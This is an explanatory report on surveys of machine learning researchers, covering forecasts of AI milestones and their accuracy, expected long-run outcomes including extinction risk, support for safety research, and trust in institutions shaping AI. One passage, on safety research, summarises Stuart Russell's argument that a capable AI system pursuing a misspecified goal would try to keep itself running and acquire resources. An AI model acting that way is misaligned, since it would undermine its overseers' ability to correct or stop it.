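Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant link between when respondents expected HLMI and when they expected milestones such as AI writing a bestseller. They analyzed 782 milestone forecasts from 266 people (p = 0.70 in one model and 0.79 in another). In the first model, a respondent who expected HLMI to take twice as long gave milestone dates only about 5% further away. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16% closer to 31% further away, so there could still be a moderate link.

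Perhaps researchers estimate a date for HLMI from a separate, vaguer impression rather than by adding up nearer advances. Noise could also hide a connection between the milestone and HLMI forecasts, since each person forecast only three milestones and many 50% dates came from extending a fitted curve.

The milestones are a weak guide to whose HLMI forecast to believe. Researchers who expected the milestones early did not, on the whole, give noticeably earlier dates for HLMI. The team intended to check whether the more accurate milestone forecasters gave different HLMI dates. Outsiders can't check this because the individual answers are private.

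### The early scores

The team made its own count of the milestones met as of 1 January 2022. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, had beaten top poker players in July 2019, about two years before the 2016 respondents' 50% date, so the 2019 survey left poker out. The team also counted the Atari milestone as met by DeepMind's Agent57. The 2016 respondents' 50% date for that milestone was late 2033, so the 2019 respondents' date of 2024 was a large improvement.

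The team simulated the forecasts 10,000 times, with each milestone happening or not according to its forecast probability. In the simulations of the 2016 forecasts, an average of 3.9 milestones happened by the start of 2022, with a 95% range of 1 to 7. Two actually happened. For the 2019 forecasts, the average was 1.65, with a range of 0 to 4, and one actually happened.

Progress was slower than forecast in both cases, but not significantly. This was an easy test to pass, because the result would have fallen within the range for 2019 even if no milestones had been met. The comparison was also a little unfair to the 2016 respondents, who had forecast what would be feasible, not what someone would do. The team suspected that AI could already reach some of the language milestones, but knew of nobody who had tried recent models on them.

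Levermore (2023) scored all 32 milestones from the 2016 survey as of February 2023, using the *Brier score*. This is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The researchers scored 0.21. Levermore judged that AI had reached ten milestones, and estimated that the forecasts implied about nine. The score would have been about 0.27 if respondents had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. Swapping the forecasts among the milestones at random gave 0.31, so the researchers seem to have had some idea of which milestones would come first. Levermore rounded most probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90% and acknowledged that some verdicts were subjective.

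The writer Scott Alexander graded the same list later in 2023, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and differed only on the high-school essay, which he counted as done. By his count, the respondents' 50% dates were too early for six milestones, too late for six, and right to the year for the essay and the win at poker.

The respondents to the 2022 AI Impacts survey predicted the same milestones far less accurately. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected and none came later. Some of these had already happened when they answered, including AI winning at poker, which they expected in 2027.

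Alexander suspects that people answer according to how hard a task sounds, giving about three years for an easy task, five to ten for a medium one and about fifty for a hard one, regardless of the year in which they are asked. Such answers would have looked excellent in 2016, when the medium tasks were about that far off, but poor in 2022, when they were months away.

The raw answers to the GovAI survey partly fit this. In 2016, the median estimate of the time until an even chance of success was exactly 10 years for eight of the 18 shared milestones. Respondents seem to have used 10 as a round number for "not soon" rather than working out each estimate separately. By 2019 only four milestones had a median of exactly 10 years, and the estimates for mathematics had fallen sharply, so respondents weren't just repeating the same numbers.

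### What has happened since

The 2019 survey's five-year forecasts ran until autumn 2024. The next table compares the median probabilities published by Zhang and colleagues with what AI had achieved by then. The last column gives the latest clear outcome and its date. "Not reached" means not reached by that date, so AI may have succeeded since.

| Milestone | Forecast chance within 5 years | Happened by autumn 2024? | Squared error | Outcome and date |
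|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 90% | No | 0.81 | Not reached, 2024 |
| Atari | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | Reached, March 2020 |
| Voice actor | 68% | Unclear | – | No decisive test with expert listeners |
| IKEA chair | 50% | No | 0.25 | Not reached, 2024 |
| Laundry | 50% | No | 0.25 | Not reached, 2024 |
| Software vulnerability | 50% | Missed by weeks | 0.25 | Reached, November 2024 |
| History essay | 50% | Probably | 0.25 | Probably reached, 2023–24 |
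| Transcription | 40% | Yes | 0.36 | Reached, 2022 |
| Python code | 40% | Yes | 0.36 | Reached, 2021 |
| LEGO | 30% | No | 0.09 | Not reached, 2024 |
| Translation | 30% | Unclear | – | Probably reached, 2024 |
| Driving | 20% | Unclear | – | Partly reached, 2024 |
| Putnam | 20% | No | 0.04 | Reached, late 2025 |
| Hacking final | 20% | No | 0.04 | Not reached, 2024 |
| Top 40 song | 15% | No | 0.02 | Not reached, November 2025 |
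| Bestseller | 8% | No | 0.01 | Not reached, 2024 |
| Theorems | 3% | No | 0.00 | Proofs reached, 2026; choice of theorems unclear |

**Mathematics.** The 2019 forecast gave AI an even chance of matching the best human entrants in the Putnam competition by 2030. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human had scored 90. Those problems had been public for almost a year, but the following month a system from the start-up Axiom solved all 12 problems from the new contest, some of them after the human entrants' time had run out.

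Theorem proving was further ahead of schedule. By late 2026, about 18 years before the forecast date of 2044, AI systems had solved several famous open problems, which is far more than an ordinary paper needs to get into a leading journal. But the survey's milestone requires AI to prove theorems good enough for such a journal "routinely and autonomously", and to come up with them too. Mathematicians had posed the famous problems, so solving them doesn't show that AI can choose theorems worth proving.

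Levermore and Alexander both counted the Python milestone as reached, and Alexander dated it to 2021, seven years before the forecast. The question describes a system that is given a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, then writes the program. Language models' training data already included many copies of standard sorting programs, so the models met the standard in an easier way than the question seems to describe.

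By 2024, models could probably write a ten-page college essay that would earn a high grade, a harder task than the high-school essay that Alexander judged AI able to write in 2023. The translation milestone requires AI to match a person who is fluent in both languages but has no training in translation. In tests that Jianhao Yan and colleagues published in 2024, GPT-4 made about as many errors as junior translators, who should be better than an untrained person. The tests covered Chinese, English, Russian and Hindi, while the milestone covers most popular languages, including Czech and Arabic.

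Both scorers accepted that AI could transcribe speech as well as a typical person by early 2023, but neither thought it could yet pass for a voice actor. Synthetic speech has improved since, but the milestone requires recordings that an expert listener can't tell from an actor's, so tests on the general public can't show whether AI has reached it.

**Hacking.** Google's AI agent Big Sleep found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program that runs on most phones and computers. Google published the discovery on 1 November 2024. That was within five years for people who answered the corrected questionnaire in March 2020, but too late for those who answered in the main round, whose five years had ended by 13 October.

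The milestone of winning a hacking final is much harder to judge. An autonomous system called Mayhem played against human teams at DEF CON in 2016 and came last. The milestone requires a win over the best human team while that team makes no substantial use of AI. Strong teams now have good reason to use AI, so a win in an ordinary final might not count, and someone may have to arrange a special match to test the milestone.

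**Driving.** In December 2024, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re published a comparison covering 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims than human drivers. This is strong evidence on safety, but the milestone also requires driving efficiently and in a wide range of conditions, and these cars drove in a few American cities where it rarely snows.

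**Robots.** In 2018, the year before the survey, robot arms at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore assembled the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes. The researchers had programmed the order of the steps, but the furniture milestone requires a fully autonomous robot to follow the standard manual and beat the median human. In October 2024, the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a robot unloading a dryer and folding the clothes, but it was slower than a shop assistant. By then, robots could join LEGO bricks but could not build an arbitrary set from its instructions.

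**Angry Birds.** Researchers were most confident that AI would beat the best humans at this game, in which players knock down towers with a catapult, but it still hadn't. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that academic laboratories with limited computing power had won the game's AI competition in most years. The milestone may have been feasible for some time, with no large company attempting it. The competition's organisers thought it was harder, because deep learning was poorly suited to a game in which the system sees only video.

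**Charts.** "Walk My Walk", by the AI-generated act Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads in November 2025. Few people still pay for downloads, so topping that chart is much easier than reaching the Top 40. Good music or writing doesn't automatically chart or sell, and a bestseller also needs a publisher and many readers.

The table omits six milestones forecast in 2019, because their outcomes are even harder to judge or rest on older verdicts. Levermore and Alexander agreed that by early 2023 AI could group unfamiliar images and explain its moves in games, but could not recognise objects from a single picture, provide phone banking or work out the physics of a virtual world. The 2019 version of the game milestone requires the explanation to help a novice improve, and testing that would take an experiment with learners. The list they scored didn't include speed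 records in open-world games.

### How good were the five-year forecasts?

The Brier score for *N* forecasts is

*B* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *o*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the forecast probability and *o*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Python had a 40% forecast and happened, so its error is (0.4 − 1)<sup>2</sup> = 0.36. The Putnam had a 20% forecast and hadn't happened, so its error is 0.2<sup>2</sup> = 0.04. For the bestseller, at 8%, it is 0.0064.

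The errors for the 14 milestones with a verdict add up to 2.77, which gives a Brier score of 0.20. The uncertain verdicts on the essay and the vulnerability don't affect the score, because both forecasts were 50%, which gives an error of 0.25 whether or not the milestone was met. Using respondents' mean probabilities instead of their medians gives a score of 0.19.

Other verdicts change the score more. The score for all 17 milestones ranges from 0.18 to 0.26, depending on how one judges the three unclear cases (the voice actor, translation and driving). For the Atari milestone, the GovAI team counted Agent57 as a success, but Levermore and Alexander did not accept that AI had beaten professionals at all Atari games. Agent57 beat the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 games, but there are many more Atari games. Counting Atari as a failure would raise the 14-milestone score from 0.20 to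 0.24.

A score of 0.20 is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But four of the 14 milestones happened, if the essay counts and the vulnerability doesn't, and giving all 14 a 29% chance would also have scored 0.20. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody could have known in 2019 that 29% of them would happen. It still suggests that the researchers' knowledge of the individual tasks added little overall.

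Angry Birds accounts for 29% of the total error. Without it, the researchers score 0.15, clearly better than giving every milestone the same probability. There are so few milestones that this one can change whether the researchers look skilled. On average, they gave a 53% probability to the milestones that happened and 34% to those that didn't, so they weren't guessing at random.

The deadline also makes their forecasts look more accurate. The 20% forecast for the Putnam added only 0.04 to the total because AI had not matched the best entrants by the autumn of 2024. If the deadline had been at the end of 2025, the same forecast would have added 0.64. The Brier score treats an event that happens soon after the deadline the same as one that never happens, which is a serious weakness for judging whether people understood the pace of progress.

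### Where were they too slow, and where too hopeful?

Researchers forecast the milestones in the wrong order. They gave an even chance of robots folding laundry by 2026, AI writing simple Python by 2028 and AI matching the best Putnam entrants by 2030. AI wrote simple Python in 2021 and won at the Putnam in 2025, but in 2024 robots still could not fold clothes as well and as fast as a shop assistant. Levermore had seen the same pattern in the 2016 forecasts, with progress faster than expected in text and code and slower in games and robotics.

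The revisions between the surveys were mostly in the right direction. The forecast for the Putnam moved 29 years earlier, about five years less than it should have. The forecast for theorem proving moved 12 years earlier but was still far too late.

One likely reason for the pattern is that AI could learn from an enormous amount of written mathematics and code, and a computer can often check whether the answer is correct. Robots have far less recorded experience to learn from and must handle objects such as crumpled shirts and loose screws. Respondents in 2019 had seen language models improve, but GPT-3 had not yet been released, and few people knew what larger models would be able to do.

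Some of the apparent overconfidence comes from how the question was worded. Asking when someone will *achieve* a milestone makes the outcome easier to check, but it also requires respondents to guess what laboratories will choose to work on. Companies had strong reasons to build systems that write code and much weaker reasons to build systems that win at Angry Birds.

Researchers underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and coding and overestimated how fast household robots would improve. HLMI requires both intellectual and physical work, so these errors don't show whether their 2060 forecast is too late or too early. They do give a reason to doubt forecasts in which AI masters simple manual jobs before difficult intellectual ones.

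## Did they expect a good outcome, and did they want more safety research?

A date for HLMI leaves open whether people would be better off with it. The team therefore asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity in the long run. In 2019, 373 people from the two samples answered. Zhang and colleagues published the median probability for each outcome beside the 2016 results:

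| Long-run effect on humanity | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g., rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction) | 5% | 2% |

The medians in the 2019 column add up to only 75%, although the survey software made each person's answers add up to 100%. Each median is calculated separately, and the person in the middle for one outcome may not be in the middle for another, so the missing 25 points don't represent a sixth outcome.

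The median probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, but the mean was 7% because some gave much higher probabilities. At least half gave 2% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 11%.

Unlike the medians, the means add up to 100%. On average, respondents gave 18% to a neutral outcome, 16% to "on balance bad" and 7% to "extremely bad", which leaves 59% for the two good outcomes. They were optimistic, but still gave a 23% chance to a bad outcome.

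About 11% of respondents, or some 40 people, gave the two good outcomes a combined probability of 100%. Zhang and colleagues suggested that this could be overconfidence, which seems right, because these people ruled out even a neutral effect from a technology that nobody had built. Some, though, may have left a box at zero when they meant 1% or 2%.

### One score for five answers

The team also reduced each person's five answers to a single score. It valued the outcomes from +2 for "extremely good" to −2 for "extremely bad", multiplied each value by its probability and added the results. Suppose a respondent called Dana gives the five outcomes 20%, 40%, 25%, 10% and 5%, from best to worst. Dana's score is

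(2 × 0.20) + (1 × 0.40) + (0 × 0.25) − (1 × 0.10) − (2 × 0.05) = 0.60

This is almost the same as the 0.59 that Zhang and colleagues reported for 2019, which is a little over halfway from "more or less neutral" to "on balance good". The 2016 score was 0.52, not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.08). One of the paper's charts labels the 0.59 as a median, but the test compares means, which were about 0.61 and 0.52. Either way, the score rose by less than a tenth of the distance between two neighbouring outcomes.

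The 68 people who answered in both years averaged 0.48 in 2016 and 0.47 in 2019, so there is little sign that individuals changed their minds. The newly contacted researchers averaged 0.63, but they had read an easier-to-meet definition of HLMI, and machines that beat typical workers at most tasks may sound less dangerous than machines that beat people at everything. The team pooled the two samples because the 0.15 gap between them wasn't significant (p = 0.14). But the gap was larger than the whole rise since 2016, so the new definition or the change in respondents could account for all of the rise.

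The score also doesn't show how likely researchers thought an extremely bad outcome was, which is the risk many readers would care about most. If Erik gives a 65% chance to "extremely good" and a 35% chance to "extremely bad", meaning something on the scale of extinction, he scores 0.60, the same as Dana, who expects a modest improvement. The scale treats "extremely bad" as only twice as bad as "on balance bad", though few people would judge extinction that way. A score of 0.59 is a reasonable summary of which way researchers leaned, but a poor guide to whether they thought HLMI was safe enough to build.

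### Did they see a 2% chance of extinction?

The 2% median is not the probability of human extinction, though Zhang and colleagues came close to describing it that way in their supplementary text. They wrote "2% noting it could lead to human extinction", as if 2% were a share of the respondents.

The option covered more than extinction, which was only an example in brackets, so a respondent could also have counted a permanent worldwide dictatorship or a war that killed most people. Respondents also had to assume that HLMI would exist. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that HLMI would ever exist, and a 4% chance of an extremely bad result if it did, would have answered 4% even though they put the overall risk at 2%.

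If respondents regarded extinction as extremely bad and answered consistently, their median probability for extinction caused by HLMI would have been at most 2%, the median for the whole "extremely bad" category. But people aren't always consistent about small probabilities, as the 2022 survey showed.

That survey repeated the five-outcome question and added two direct ones, because the old option "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", according to *2022 AI expert survey results*. One asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median was 5%, the same as for "extremely bad" that year. The other asked about the same catastrophe happening because humans could not control AI. Its median was 10%, which is inconsistent with the first answer because a catastrophe can't be more likely to happen from one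 particular cause than from any cause. AI Impacts noted that different people answered the two questions, so the difference could be noise, or respondents could have found the more detailed scenario more plausible.

The matching 5% figures suggest that many people who gave a probability for "extremely bad" had something close to extinction in mind, at least in 2022. The match is weak evidence, though, because people tend to choose round numbers such as 1%, 5% and 10%. The direct questions also cover disempowerment, so they don't isolate extinction either.

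Rounding also matters for the fall from 5% in 2016 to 2% in 2019. If many answers sit at exactly 5%, a fairly small change in who responds can move the median down to the next popular number. The team tested the change in the overall score but not in this answer. After the 2016 survey, AI Impacts thought it notable that scientists gave their own field a 5% chance of an outcome close to extinction. It also warned that this could turn out to be "misuse of small probabilities", and that warning applies to the 2% as well.

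### Optimism had faded by 2022

Researchers were more worried in the summer of 2022 than in either earlier survey. The medians for the two good outcomes fell to 10% and 20%, and the mean for "extremely bad" was 14%, twice the 2019 figure. AI Impacts didn't report an overall score, but the published means are enough to calculate one, because the average of everyone's scores equals the score of the average answers:

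(2 × 0.24) + 0.26 − 0.17 − (2 × 0.14) = 0.29

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of HLMI | 2016 | Mostly 2019 | 2016 |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Mean for "extremely bad" | – | 7% | 14% |
| Average score | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The 2016 and 2022 surveys used the same definition and drew on the same two conferences, so the fall from 0.52 to 0.29 is better evidence of a real change than the small rise in 2019. The 2022 score is also well below the 95% confidence interval for the 2016 score, about 0.44 to 0.59. ChatGPT can't have caused the fall, because the 2022 survey closed almost four months before ChatGPT was released.

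Answers again varied widely around the average. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, while 25% gave it a 0% chance.

By the autumn of 2023, the share giving at least a 10% chance of disaster had dropped to 38%, the figure *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites. Grace and colleagues found shares between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the question's wording. The 2023 respondents expected HLMI 13 years earlier than the 2022 respondents did, so shorter timelines evidently didn't make researchers as a group more likely to see a substantial risk of disaster.

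Most of the 2023 respondents (68.3%) still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction, so about a third of all respondents were hopeful overall yet saw a risk that most industries would consider intolerable. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

In 2023, 1,321 people answered the direct question about extinction or disempowerment, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer in the 40% to 60% range when the audience at a Harvard event answered a slightly altered version before the event started. The study attributes much of the difference to who chose to attend, along with changes in the question and two years of AI progress. The Harvard audience is an extreme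 case of the self-selection that may also affect the researcher surveys.

### More safety research, but of what kind?

The team also asked how much priority AI safety research should have "relative to today". Of the 284 people who answered, 68% chose "more" or "much more", with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 73%. In 2016 the figure was 47%. (The text of the 2016 paper gives 48%, and AI Impacts later gave 49%.)

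| Priority for AI safety research | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Less | 6% | 4% | 9% |
| About the same | 41% | 24% | 20% |
| More | 35% | 38% | 35% |
| Much more | 12% | 30% | 33% |
| Don't know | – | 3% | – |

Nearly all of the rise between 2016 and 2019 was in the share of respondents who answered "much more", which went from 12% to 30%. But the two surveys described safety research differently, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that this might explain the change.

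| | 2016 survey | 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Research aimed primarily at minimising AI's potential risks, not at improving its capabilities | Research that makes AI more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what its operator intends |
| Examples | Making AI easier to interpret for the sake of safety; long-term existential risks; formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification); policy research on public benefits | Making AI easier to interpret; coping with unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs; matching the operator's true intentions |
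| Who would give it priority | Society | For instance, industry, academia and governments |

The 2019 definition sounds much more like ordinary good engineering. Hardly anyone opposes robust and trustworthy systems, and many machine learning researchers already worked on misleading inputs without any interest in existential risk. The 2016 definition excluded work done mainly to improve capabilities and named existential risk as an example, which could have put off people who thought the subject speculative. The team changed the definition after consulting AI safety researchers, so the new one may well describe the field better, but the change makes the comparison with 2016 unreliable.

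AI Impacts went back to the 2016 definition in its 2022 survey and still found 69% in favour of giving safety research more priority, so support on the old wording rose by about 20 points in six years. Nobody knows how much of that rise had happened by 2019. If support grew steadily, it would have stood at about 59% that autumn, and the new wording would explain about 9 of the 21 points between 47% and 68%. The wording might explain none of the gap if opinion had already shifted by 2019, or all of it if opinion shifted only later. A roughly even split between the new wording and a real change in opinion seems a sensible guess.

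Answers to another question suggest that the change of opinion between 2016 and 2022 was real. Both surveys presented the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an AI system pursuing a goal that leaves out something people value may sacrifice that thing completely, and that a capable system will try to keep running and acquire resources to finish its task. The share of respondents who placed this problem in the top two of five levels of importance rose from 39% in Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey to 58% in 2022.

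Far fewer people, 8% in 2016 and 27% in 2022, thought Russell's problem was more valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI. In 2019, 68% wanted more safety research, but that is easy to want when the question doesn't mention what would get less money or attention. In 2023, respondents again broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should get more priority, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity.

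### Did those who knew the field want more of it?

Before the priority question, respondents read a definition of AI safety research and rated their familiarity with it from 0 to 4. 3% chose 0, which may have meant they had never heard of it, and 15% chose 4, which may have meant they had worked on it. The most common rating was 2, which 32% chose. Researchers in industry and academia gave almost the same average rating.

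Familiarity was only weakly linked to priority. On the priority scale, where 0 means "about the same" and 1 means "more", the team's regression predicts 0.71 for someone not familiar at all and 1.11 for someone very familiar. The link was not significant after Holm's correction, and it weakened slightly when the team controlled for gender, region and workplace. Gender was more strongly linked to priority. Men's answers were about half a point lower than those of other respondents with similar backgrounds, and that difference remained significant after the correction.

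Familiarity with safety research was only weakly linked to support for more of it, so a small group of safety specialists can't have produced the 68%. Most respondents who knew little about the field also wanted more of it. Support was therefore broad, but perhaps also shallow, since some respondents knew the field only from the survey's short, appealing description.

The familiarity ratings may also be too high. The survey defined AI safety so widely that someone who had studied misleading inputs to image classifiers could fairly claim to have worked on it without knowing the arguments about losing control of advanced systems. A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had "limited exposure to core AI safety concepts".

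## Which institutions did they trust to shape AI?

The team also asked researchers to suppose that an organisation was in a position to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI, and to rate how much they would trust it to act in the public's best interests. The options were no trust at all (0), not too much (1), a fair amount (2) and a great deal (3). 434 people gave 2,288 ratings, about five each.

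The table gives the mean scores from the journal version of the governance paper by Zhang and colleagues. The margins show 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors. For example, Google's interval is 1.35 ± 0.14.

| Organisation | Mean trust (0 to 3) | Margin | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific associations | 2.12 | ±0.12 | 104 |
| An intergovernmental AI laboratory similar to CERN | 2.08 | ±0.12 | 114 |
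| European Union (EU) | 1.98 | ±0.12 | 114 |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | ±0.12 | 103 |
| United Nations (UN) | 1.74 | ±0.16 | 122 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 | ±0.16 | 113 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | ±0.14 | 118 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 | ±0.18 | 99 |
| Google | 1.35 | ±0.14 | 131 |
| Own government (researchers outside the US) | 1.33 | ±0.16 | 100 |
| Apple | 1.05 | ±0.14 | 117 |
| US government | 0.94 | ±0.14 | 113 |
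| Amazon | 0.88 | ±0.12 | 108 |
| Own military (researchers outside the US) | 0.83 | ±0.16 | 106 |
| US military (researchers in the US) | 0.73 | ±0.20 | 56 |
| Tencent | 0.69 | ±0.12 | 116 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | ±0.12 | 104 |
| Alibaba | 0.57 | ±0.10 | 131 |
| Baidu | 0.50 | ±0.10 | 134 |
| Chinese government | 0.38 | ±0.12 | 115 |
| Chinese military (researchers in the US) | 0.30 | ±0.16 | 60 |

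The questionnaire's example of a scientific association was the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers. CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva funded by a group of mostly European states. The Partnership on AI brings together tech companies, academics and civil society groups. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are Chinese tech companies.

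The researchers put the most trust in scientific and international bodies, less in most Western companies, and the least in militaries, Facebook and all the Chinese institutions. This broad order is clear, but the exact ranking is much less certain. OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepMind and Google are within 0.15 of each other, and chance could easily have produced those gaps and the ones among the top three. The EU's lead over the UN is more certain (p = 0.01), and so is Facebook's place well below the other American companies and level with the Chinese ones.

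The rows for governments and militaries cover different groups of people. Only researchers working outside the United States rated "their own" government and military, and they trusted their government more than their military (p < 0.001). Everyone could rate the US government, which averaged 0.94. The 55 raters who worked in the United States gave it an average of 1.11, so the other 58 must have averaged about 0.78.

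### Researchers and the American public

The team compared the researchers' answers with an earlier survey of the public, reported in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019). Between 6 and 14 June 2018, the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 American adults from its online panel. It kept the 2,000 who best matched the adult population on gender, age, race and education, then weighted their answers, partly by how they had voted in the 2016 presidential election. The sample therefore resembles the country in those respects, but people who join online panels may still differ from those who don't.

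The public answered two questions on the same four-point scale, one about their confidence in organisations to *develop* AI in the public's best interests and one about their confidence in them to *manage* its development and use. Each person rated five of 15 organisations on each question. The two lists overlapped, but the US military appeared only under "develop" and the UN only under "manage".

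| Organisation | Researchers, 2019 | Public, "develop" | Public, "manage" |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military | 0.73 (in the US) | 1.56 | – |
| US government | 1.11 (in the US) | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| UN | 1.74 | – | 1.06 |
| Scientific associations | 2.12 | – | 1.35 |
| CERN-like body | 2.08 | 1.42 | 1.27 |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | – | 1.35 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
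| Apple | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.20 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The public and machine learning researchers disagreed most about the military. The public trusted it most, tied with university researchers, a group the 2019 survey didn't ask about. Machine learning researchers working in the United States rated it well below "not too much trust", which fits with their reluctance to see colleagues work on weapons. Researchers trusted the UN more than the public did, rating it 1.74 compared with the public's 1.06. The two groups roughly agreed on Google and Microsoft, and both trusted Facebook least of the American companies.

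These comparisons are inexact because researchers answered a single question about shaping both the development and the use of "advanced" AI. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of opinion research, warns that results in this area depend heavily on how a question is framed. The public survey gives some idea of how much the wording mattered here. The "develop" score was 0.09 to 0.16 higher than the "manage" score for Google, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and the CERN-like body, and 0.06 lower for Facebook. If the effect was similar for the military and the UN, switching verbs would move their scores by perhaps 0.1 or 0.2, which is too little to explain much of the 0.83 and 0.68 gaps.

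Nationality doesn't explain them either. Researchers working in the United States rated the UN 1.77, slightly higher than researchers as a whole did. The 17 raters with an American first degree gave the US military only 0.92, so its low rating doesn't come only from the many US-based researchers who came from abroad.

A better explanation may be that people carry over their general opinion of an institution to questions about AI. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that 83% of American adults had at least a fair amount of general confidence in the military to act in the public interest. GovAI (2019) drew the same conclusion about the public's answers as a whole in its full report on the 2018 survey. Researchers may do the same but start from different opinions, since they are highly educated, internationally mobile and mostly young. Comparing them with Americans of similar age and education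 would show how much of the gap has to do with knowing about AI. Half of the data for this is available, because GovAI put the public survey's individual answers in the Harvard Dataverse, an open archive.

Facebook's score also partly reflects the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In April 2018, two months before the public survey, Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress about the political consultancy, which had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. But the scandal can't have been the only cause, because Zhang and Dafoe had already found unusually low confidence in the company in a pilot survey in July 2017.

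#### Two problems with the published comparison

The governance paper's chart comparing the groups can mislead. For organisations that were on both public lists, it shows an average of the "develop" and "manage" scores, but some of these averages are impossible because they are lower than both scores. Facebook's average is 0.78, although its two scores were 0.85 and 0.91, and Apple's and Amazon's averages have the same problem. The paper gives no explanation, and the separate scores in the table above are safer to use.

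The chart also gives scores for "tech companies": 0.98 among researchers and 1.33 among the public. The public rated the phrase "tech companies" itself, and scored it higher than most of the individual companies. Researchers never saw that phrase, and their 0.98 is the average of all their ratings of ten named companies, including three Chinese companies that the public wasn't asked about. On the five companies that both groups rated, researchers averaged 1.06 and the public about 1.2, so researchers trusted big tech only slightly less than the public did. Researchers' ratings differed more between companies, with a gap of 0.85 between the most and least trusted of the five, about twice the public's gap.

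### Did people trust their own side?

The team broke the scores down by where respondents took their first degree. The largest differences are between people educated in the United States and those educated in China. The number of ratings is in brackets.

| Organisation | First degree from the US | First degree from China |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | 0.14 (27) | 1.30 (14) |
| US government | 1.08 (23) | 1.00 (19) |
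| Tencent | 0.54 (23) | 1.59 (17) |
| Alibaba | 0.41 (32) | 1.31 (18) |
| Baidu | 0.44 (32) | 1.00 (19) |
| Microsoft | 1.38 (30) | 1.90 (16) |
| Google | 1.41 (32) | 1.71 (17) |
| Facebook | 0.55 (23) | 1.10 (16) |
| EU | 1.64 (25) | 2.06 (16) |

These scores come from very small groups. Most of the scores for people educated in China have a margin of 0.3 to 0.4 in either direction, and DeepMind's comes from nine people. The difference in trust in the Chinese government is large enough to stand out anyway, but the differences for Google and the EU could be mostly noise.

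People with Chinese degrees also gave higher scores in general. In a regression that controlled for which organisations each person had rated, their trust scores were 0.32 to 0.40 points higher than those of every other group. Their high scores for Tencent and Alibaba might therefore reflect more trust in companies generally, or a more generous use of the scale, rather than a preference for Chinese companies.

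To separate the two, the team fitted a model with an *interaction*, a term that lets the gap between Western and Chinese companies differ between the two groups of respondents:

trust = 0.46 + 0.71*W* + 0.83*C* − 0.44*WC*

Here *W* is 1 for a Western company and 0 for a Chinese one, and *C* is 1 for a respondent with a first degree from China and 0 for one with a first degree from the United States. For people educated in the United States, the model's estimate is 0.46 for Chinese companies and 0.46 + 0.71 for Western companies, which is about 1.16 using the unrounded coefficients. For people educated in China, the estimates are 1.29 and 1.56.

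The gap in favour of Western companies was therefore 0.71 in one group and 0.27 in the other, and the interaction is the difference between those gaps. If people educated in China had simply been more generous to everyone, the interaction would have been about zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.74 to −0.14, which is good evidence of a real difference in how the groups saw the two kinds of company, though its size is uncertain. (The text of the paper gives p < 0.001 for this result, but the coefficient and its standard error imply about 0.005, which agrees with the paper's table.)

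National loyalty alone doesn't explain this pattern. People with Chinese degrees still trusted Western companies more than Chinese ones, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Most of them also worked outside China, and people who stayed might have answered differently. The Americans' very low scores for Chinese companies contribute as much to the pattern as anyone's enthusiasm does. Familiarity could also matter, since someone who grew up using Tencent's products knows more about the company than its reputation abroad.

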